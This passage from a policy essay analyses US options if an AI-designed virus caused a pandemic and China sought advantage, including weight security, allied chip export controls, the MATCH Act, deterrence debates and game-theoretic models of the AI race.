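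which means that p must be above about 91%. Now suppose that another measure prevents the same harm but costs only 1 if they are wrong, such as briefly blocking some foreign customers from American models. It is worthwhile when p is above about 9%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single standard of proof for every measure would be a mistake. After a few days, officials might reasonably be 30% sure that China was responsible, which would be enough for the temporary block but far too little for sabotage. Waiting also does harm, since people keep dying and evidence can disappear. That harm would justify acting on weaker evidence when a measure is easy to reverse, but rarely when it could start a war.

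### What Washington could do within weeks

**Securing model weights.** American companies could quickly protect their models' trained parameters by reducing the number of employees with access, requiring two people to approve any copy, and limiting how much data leaves the servers. If a model took up 2,000 gigabytes and the servers released only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy it. Stronger protection against a state intelligence service, such as new hardware, would take longer. None of this would prevent distillation or recover an open-weight model. But it would make theft of the weights, one of China's largest possible gains, harder, and China could hardly call it an attack.

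New limits on chip sales to China could take effect within days, but they would make little difference in the first few weeks because chips already in China would keep working. Cutting off China's remote access to chips abroad would work faster, though the November rule already restricts much of it. Some controls would also need help from suppliers in allied countries. The commission wanted more experts and enforcement agents for the department's export control bureau, and the government would have to hire and train them before a crisis.

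Sobolik's memo reports facts that support a strong argument against new chip controls during a pandemic, although he doesn't make that argument. Nearly 80% of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on manufacturing inputs from China, and by some measures the country relied more on China for protective equipment in 2025 than during COVID-19. Beijing could respond to chip controls by holding back masks or drug ingredients, which Americans would need more urgently than China would need new chips. Supporters of controls can reply that giving in would encourage Beijing to use this pressure again. Washington would have less to fear from retaliation if it reduced its dependence before a pandemic.

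American officials have disagreed about whether chip controls strengthen the country's position. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own. Others, including the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have wanted broader limits. CNAS (2026) says the United States should ensure that its resources and technology don't aid Chinese AI development. It also recommends diplomatic channels with allies and China, so its position is not purely unilateral.

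The government could speed up the use of American AI against the pandemic by asking companies to give researchers computing power for designing vaccines, finding drugs and tracking mutations. Much of the equipment already exists, so this work could begin within days, although laboratories would still need time to test the models' output.

The commission's main recommendation in 2024 was much broader. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that requires suppliers to fill some orders before others. The original Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, and an AGI programme that started during the outbreak would probably do little before the emergency ended. But the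 government could use the same priority system to get computers to vaccine researchers within weeks.

The commission had wanted the AGI programme for reasons unrelated to disease, so if Congress used the pandemic to pass it, Washington might itself be exploiting the crisis. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. Transformer reports that opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing used this approach in 2024 by warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Congress would find it even harder to carefully examine a proposal that mentioned both China and a deadly virus.

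**Intelligence collection.** Spy agencies could quickly direct satellites and analysts towards Chinese data centres, chip shipments and unusual purchases. They would learn more if they already had a baseline. CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and when frontier systems pass important thresholds.

Intelligence collection could also become exploitation. Searching Chinese networks for evidence of where the virus came from would help answer a question that affects everyone, but if American hackers stole vaccine research for American companies, they would be doing what American prosecutors accuse Chinese hackers of doing in 2020.

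**Withholding technical details.** Investigators might find the conversations in which an AI model helped someone design the virus. Keeping these secret could make it harder for another person to repeat the process, and would stop rival developers from learning from them. Withholding the virus's genome would achieve much less, because any well-equipped laboratory with a patient sample could sequence it within days. The delay would still do harm. If infections doubled every week, a week's delay in testing would double the number of people infected before testing began.

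Some information could help someone make another virus. Washington could address this concern by publishing the genome and medical findings while giving the design method only to a small group of investigators. Withholding medical information to gain an advantage over China would be harder to defend than China's delay in releasing the COVID-19 genome, because Washington would know from that case how much harm delay can do.

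**Threats and sabotage.** *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack or, in an extreme case, by bombing data centres. A TIME article on the same idea, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against destabilising projects, and recommends expanding American cyberattack capabilities.

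The United States could deliver a threat within hours, and a cyberattack might interrupt a training run within weeks if American hackers already had access. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory of deterrence concerns bids for dominance. A Chinese company that released a model on schedule would not be making such a bid, so the theory gives little support for attacking it during an American pause. A crash programme to build AGI would fit the theory much better, and the programme the commission proposed for the United States might also count as a bid for dominance. If the theory is right about how states behave, such a programme could lead China to sabotage American data centres. The proposals for deterrence and for an American race therefore conflict, though both are ways for the United States to act alone.

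*Against racing to AGI* (2025) further objects that sabotage could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI progress without stopping it. It also argues that if developers made their systems very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. The paper still considers deterrence worth pursuing, especially if there is strong evidence that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

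Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such critics that capable states would probably threaten one another's most dangerous projects anyway, and they call for measures to make the situation more stable. But the two sides would need a shared understanding of what would trigger an attack, and they could hardly reach one without talking to each other. In a pandemic, they would also have to agree on how to treat a data centre that was both training general models and designing vaccines, since bombing it could kill people in both countries.

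### Measures that make sense even if China cooperates

Even if China published everything it knew about the virus and ordered its AI companies to pause, the United States would still want to secure its own companies' model weights, because criminals and terrorists might steal them too. It would also want American AI to help with vaccines and tests, and would have good reason to keep the method of designing the virus from the public. Intelligence collection could also help confirm that China had paused.

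Sobolik describes an American early-warning programme that looks for more than 30 pathogens at four international airports. He wants the government to expand it to other airports and work with countries in Europe and Asia. Because the programme already exists, officials might be able to add airports within weeks. He also proposes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, cover only genetic vaccines made in the United States. That would take much longer, since companies would need to build factories. If RAND is right that resilience helps a country compete, measures that protect people from the virus could also protect the American position in AI, whatever China does.

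If China were cooperating, new chip controls or sabotage would harm it and give it a reason to stop. The Commerce Department could instead draft tighter controls at the start of the outbreak and impose them only if investigators found, for example, that Beijing was diverting chips bought for vaccine research to a secret AGI programme.

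## The case for acting with allies

Supporters of allied coordination can accept that China would exploit a pandemic and still reject unilateral action. The more opportunistic they expect China to be, the stronger their case for working with other governments, because China can get around an American restriction by buying the same thing elsewhere. The United States would also depend on other countries for virus samples, some vaccines, and support if it accused China of causing the outbreak.

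### What allies control

Making an advanced AI chip takes equipment and parts from several countries. The Dutch company ASML has 82.9% of the market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, according to TechNode's *China’s imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that chip factories in China bought in 2023, nearly all of it for older kinds of chip, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. If only the United States bans exports, Chinese chipmakers can still buy alternatives to some American tools from other countries, but they would have few alternatives if American allies joined the ban.

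An engineered virus could first appear in a country with no part in the AI race. Scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and the United States and other countries responded with travel bans. South Africa complained that these countries were punishing it for being open. Vaccines also come from many countries; the German company BioNTech, for example, developed the COVID-19 vaccine that Pfizer sold.

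Allies could also make an accusation more credible. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, and about three weeks after the attack more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. The international chemical weapons watchdog then confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. But identifying the poison narrowed the list of suspects because few states could have made it, and an AI-designed virus might offer no such clue.

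Separate investigations can also correct one another. Suppose American officials are 30% sure China was responsible, and an investigation is three times as likely to blame China if China is responsible than if it is not. One finding against China raises the probability to 56%. Three independent findings against China raise it to 92%, while two against China and an equally strong one clearing it leave the probability at 56%. Allies that only repeat the American finding add no new evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on a single informant, handled by German intelligence, who had made up his story.

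Governments would have to prepare for a joint investigation. NTI, which ran the Munich pandemic exercise, held another exercise about an unusual outbreak in the fictional country of Vestia. The exercise revealed major gaps in how health and security officials from different countries shared information and established who was responsible. Participants also disagreed about how much to focus on finding the perpetrators as a way to deter further attacks.

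### How the chip coalition formed

Chip controls are the best test of whether allies can act together against China. In July 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to send SMIC an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the most advanced kind that ASML makes. Later controls also cover some deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, an older kind that Chinese factories already use. The table shows the main steps.

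| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips |
| July 2023 | Japan starts requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands starts requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | The United States, acting alone, restricts two older ASML models that contain American parts |
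| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of those two models |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act |

Eleven months passed between the American rules and the Dutch ones. ASML believed its existing licences allowed it to deliver machines until the end of 2023, which extended the gap to almost 15 months.

Chinese companies bought heavily during that time. An economist quoted in Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* said that Beijing was buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". China accounted for 14% of ASML's sales in 2022, according to Laoyaoba's *China's import of chipmaking equipment surge 93% despite curbs*. Its share was 8% in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third, when sales to China came to €2.44 billion. Shen (2023) reported that China's imports of Dutch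 lithography machines from January to July rose by 64.8% to $2.58 billion. In December alone they reached $1.1 billion, three times the monthly average for January to July, according to TrendForce. China spent $40 billion on chip-making equipment of all kinds in 2023, according to Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*.

Not all of these shipments resulted from waiting for allies. ASML's finance chief said they were for mature and "mid-critical" chips and were within the rules, so China could have bought many of the machines even if the Dutch had acted in October 2022. A lithography machine takes six months to a year to arrive, so customers had probably ordered most of the third quarter's deliveries before the Dutch government published its rules in June, though they could see that policy was tightening. In July 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers said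 that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought, and CSIS concluded that many tools were probably still uninstalled.

Even machines for mature chips can make more advanced ones. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports that ASML's chief executive expected Chinese companies to make chips well beyond Washington's limits with DUV machines, though with worsening results and at uneconomic cost. Both sides of the policy argument can cite this history. Washington moved first and its allies followed, which they might not have done if it had waited for them. But moving first also gave China almost a year's notice that the Dutch and Japanese might close their markets.

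### How well the coalition is holding in 2026

ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch licensing rules remain in place. The dispute is now about older machines, their maintenance, and who decides. Supporters of the MATCH Act point out that China has imported hundreds of Dutch DUV machines that need constant servicing (Vandenberg Coalition, *MATCH Act Primer*, 2026). The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions, and Washington could extend the deadline by up to 90 days (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). After that, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself if further delay would seriously harm American security. The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence act.

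*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. A week later, the Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that he was working to stop it. On 30 November, the EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". On 2 December, the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise", and France's president, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. These remarks appear in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, published by Global Times. The publisher is state-run and has an interest in playing up the quarrel, but most of the remarks come from Reuters reports.

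The allies have a lot of money at stake. China accounted for an estimated 27% to 33% of ASML's 2025 revenue, although the company expects about 20% in 2026. The allies also fear retaliation. In autumn 2025, partly because of American pressure, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The same analysis says that the American export control bureau has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments. Rebuilding the coalition in an emergency would therefore be harder for Washington than building it was in 2023.

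### What this implies for a crisis lasting weeks

Controls on chip-making tools would do almost nothing in the first weeks of a pandemic. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China's two main memory chipmakers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. The MATCH Act also allows up to 240 days for diplomacy, so the full effect might arrive 20 to 26 months after the bill became law, about twice as long as it took to get COVID-19 vaccines to patients.

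This weakens the case for rushing. If it takes at least six months to deliver a lithography machine, a month of talks gives Chinese buyers little chance to order and receive more, though they could press for early delivery of machines already on order. But suppliers with stock can ship AI chips and memory in days, so supporters of unilateral action are right that a slow or leaky negotiation over those products could defeat its purpose.

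Governments could reduce **delay** by agreeing on measures before an outbreak. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States announced new controls on chip exports to Russia, and the European Union, Japan, Britain and others committed to similar ones. They moved that fast because officials had spent the winter preparing. But those officials had watched Russian troops gather for months, and they knew who was invading. A pandemic might give no warning, and its cause might stay unknown, so allies would need plans for several possible culprits.

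The same episode shows that large coalitions can sometimes prevent **leaks**. Two days later, Western governments announced that they would block Russia's access to its foreign currency reserves, and they froze about $300 billion. Russia had left the money within their reach, and its foreign minister later said that nobody could have predicted the move. For chips, Washington might need to consult only Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands before acting, and could tell others when the measures took effect.

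**Differing interests** are harder to deal with. In a pandemic, Beijing could offer the Dutch government medicine on condition that ASML kept servicing its machines in China. Such an offer would be less tempting if allies promised to share medical supplies with any member that China penalised. Washington could also ask for less. The Dutch government prefers to decide on exports case by case, and would probably find it easier to suspend sales to a company caught misusing chips than to cut off a whole industry.

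### Doubts about Washington after it left the WHO

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His order cited the organization's handling of COVID-19, its alleged lack of political independence, and China's much smaller payments. It also ended American participation in talks on a pandemic agreement. In May 2025, China pledged an extra $500 million to the WHO over five years. The pledge probably increased Chinese influence, but funding the common response does not meet the test for exploitation.

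Allies thus have reason to wonder whether Washington would share what it learned about a new virus, or stand by a joint plan after an election. CSIS adds other grievances, including American tariffs and threats against a NATO ally. Japan and the Netherlands followed an American lead after the fact in 2023, but this distrust would make allies less likely to do so again. It is therefore a problem for unilateral action too, though supporters of that approach might conclude that Washington can no longer count on allies anyway. American officials could regain some trust by promising to publish genomes and give allied laboratories samples, a small commitment that would not require rejoining the WHO.

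The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted on 20 May 2025, is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they complete an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The negotiators missed their original May 2026 deadline for the annex. In November they reaffirmed that they would finish it in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

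The main disagreement is about what a country receives for sharing a virus. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries object that they would be giving away data with no guarantee of the resulting vaccines, according to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access could also hinder the investigation of an AI-enabled pandemic, because investigators might want to know who had downloaded the sequences of related viruses. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". If an AI-made virus appeared before mid-2027, data sharing would depend on older rules and goodwill.

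Allied work on AI and biosecurity is also mostly voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. One example they gave was a model that substantially helps non-state groups make biological weapons. Later that year, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including for biological abilities. Both governments also published guidance that year asking companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The institutes belong to an international network that develops shared testing methods. These arrangements could help allies recognise a dangerous model, but none sets out what they would do together once a virus was spreading.

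### Whether to offer China anything

Expecting exploitation doesn't rule out limited cooperation with China. Consider an American offer that gains B if China reciprocates and costs L if China exploits it. If p is the probability of exploitation, the expected gain is (1 − p)B − pL. The offer is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means that

p < B/(B + L).

With B = 3 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75, so Washington should make the offer even if it thinks exploitation is twice as likely as reciprocation. If it shares only data about the pathogen, L might fall to 0.25, which would raise the threshold to about 0.92. An official who puts p at 0.8 would not make the first offer, which has an expected loss of 0.2, but would make the second, which has an expected gain of 0.4.

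A narrower offer may also be worth less. If sharing only pathogen data also cut B to 1, the threshold would be 0.8, barely higher than before. Other offers could risk much larger losses. Giving Chinese researchers access to the weights of a frontier model might have an L of 30, and with B still at 3 the threshold would be only 0.09. The size of the potential loss, which depends on what Washington chooses to share, therefore matters as much as how far one trusts Beijing.

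The calculation assumes that the United States gains nothing if China exploits the offer, but a published genome would still help American and allied laboratories. It treats p as fixed, although Beijing might be more likely to reciprocate if Washington had kept its previous promises, and less likely after new chip controls. It also omits what Washington would learn from China's response. A small first exchange could show whether a larger one was sensible, though a government planning to exploit the larger one might behave well at first. The value of p is itself a guess, and China's mixed record during COVID-19 is compatible with a wide range of values.

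RAND researchers have reached a similar conclusion about AGI. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) summarises a paper arguing that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better placed, but would take deliberate diplomacy. Such diplomacy is easier before an outbreak than during one.

### The AI race as a prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, other RAND researchers (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) model how the two countries' choices affect each other. Each country chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives a payoff F and the other receives S. (The letters here differ from the paper's.) If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's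 chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as new biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and war.

Accelerating against a cautious rival increases a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so it is worth (0.5 − x)(F − S). The table uses F = 10, S = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes accelerating worth 2. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from RAND.

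| Shared cost c | Each country if both hold back | Each country if both accelerate | A country that accelerates alone | A country that holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither country can credibly promise to hold back. When c is 3, neither country gains by accelerating while the other holds back. It is then stable for both to hold back, but it is also stable for both to accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. This is a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues conclude that verification matters a great deal here.

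An AI-enabled pandemic could move the two governments from the first row to the second, but only if it convinced both that the dangers are larger than they had thought. One government might instead conclude that it must win at any cost because AI is so powerful, which would increase F.

The model also assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. Suppose each accelerating country added 3 units of harm. If both accelerated, each would get a payoff of 0, while a country that held back alone would still get 1, so holding back would be best whatever the other did. After a pandemic caused by an AI-made virus, it would be reasonable to think that every extra careless programme adds danger.

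In a version with repeated rounds, cooperation also depends on how soon AGI might arrive. With c = 1, accelerating alone brings a net advantage of 1 if AGI arrives in that round. Until it arrives, each country earns ordinary returns from AI. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, holding back is stable as long as its ordinary returns are at least 0.11 higher per round than those from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, they must be at least 1 higher. Leaders who believe AGI is close will therefore find restraint harder to sustain, much as in the Two Moonshots exercises.

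In RAND's model, cooperating means slowing AI development, while the threshold calculation applies to any offer, including a virus sample. The two countries could be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma over AI and still exchange samples, because neither would have to slow its AI development to do so.

The model doesn't include allies, but they could change the incentives it describes. If allied governments promised to withhold chips from whichever country accelerated, the cautious country's chance of winning might rise from 0.25 to 0.4. The advantage of accelerating would then fall from 2 to 0.8, below a cost of 1, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. In practice, allies would be much more likely to restrain China than the United States, which would change China's incentives but not America's.

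*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, accepts that a nuclear arms race might be a prisoner's dilemma. If weapons cost 1 to build and being first lets a country take 2 from its rival, each side gains by building, but both lose when both build. The post argues that the payoffs in AI are different. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are accelerating when standard investment theory predicts that extreme uncertainty would make them wait. He argues that each is racing to pre-empt the other, and that racing itself increases the risk of catastrophe. These models clarify what each argument assumes, but they don't establish the actual payoffs, and small changes in the payoffs can reverse the advice.

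### A combined policy

Washington can prepare for exploitation and offer cooperation at the same time. It could protect the weights of American models, which it can do alone, while publishing the pathogen's genome and sharing samples with any country that wants them, including China. It could keep the AI incident channel open even while accusing Beijing of wrongdoing. And it could agree with allies in advance on what would trigger tougher measures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something similar for AI in general. It argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, over winning the race or slowing it down.

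A list of triggers might look like this.

| What investigators establish | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies keep releasing models on schedule | None |
| Chinese companies divert chips bought for vaccine research to general models | Allies suspend chip sales and remote computing for those companies |
| Beijing demands looser export controls in return for medicine | Allies pool their medical supplies and tighten limits on chips and memory together |
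| A Chinese state agency steals a frontier model's weights | Allies cut off the chips and foreign data centres it would use to run and improve the model |

The first row would be the most controversial in Washington, because Chinese companies could narrow the gap without triggering a response. But continuing AI development as before is not exploitation, and allies would be unlikely to punish it. If American officials couldn't tolerate losing some of their lead, they could make their own pause narrower or negotiate a joint one.

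Each trigger needs a standard of proof, and allies should be able to check for themselves whether it has been met. The standard should be higher for measures that are harder to reverse. Each response also needs an end date or a condition for lifting it, to give Beijing a reason to change course. Allies might reasonably ask Washington to accept a limit, such as a promise not to use the emergency to pass controls it had already wanted unless a trigger had been met. The MATCH Act would test that promise if Congress had still not passed it when the outbreak began.

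Publishing the list would tell Beijing what to avoid, which is necessary for deterrence, and would make it harder for Washington to invent a pretext. It would also show Chinese officials how far they could go without consequences. Allies could publish the triggers and keep the exact responses secret, so that Chinese companies wouldn't know which chips to stockpile.
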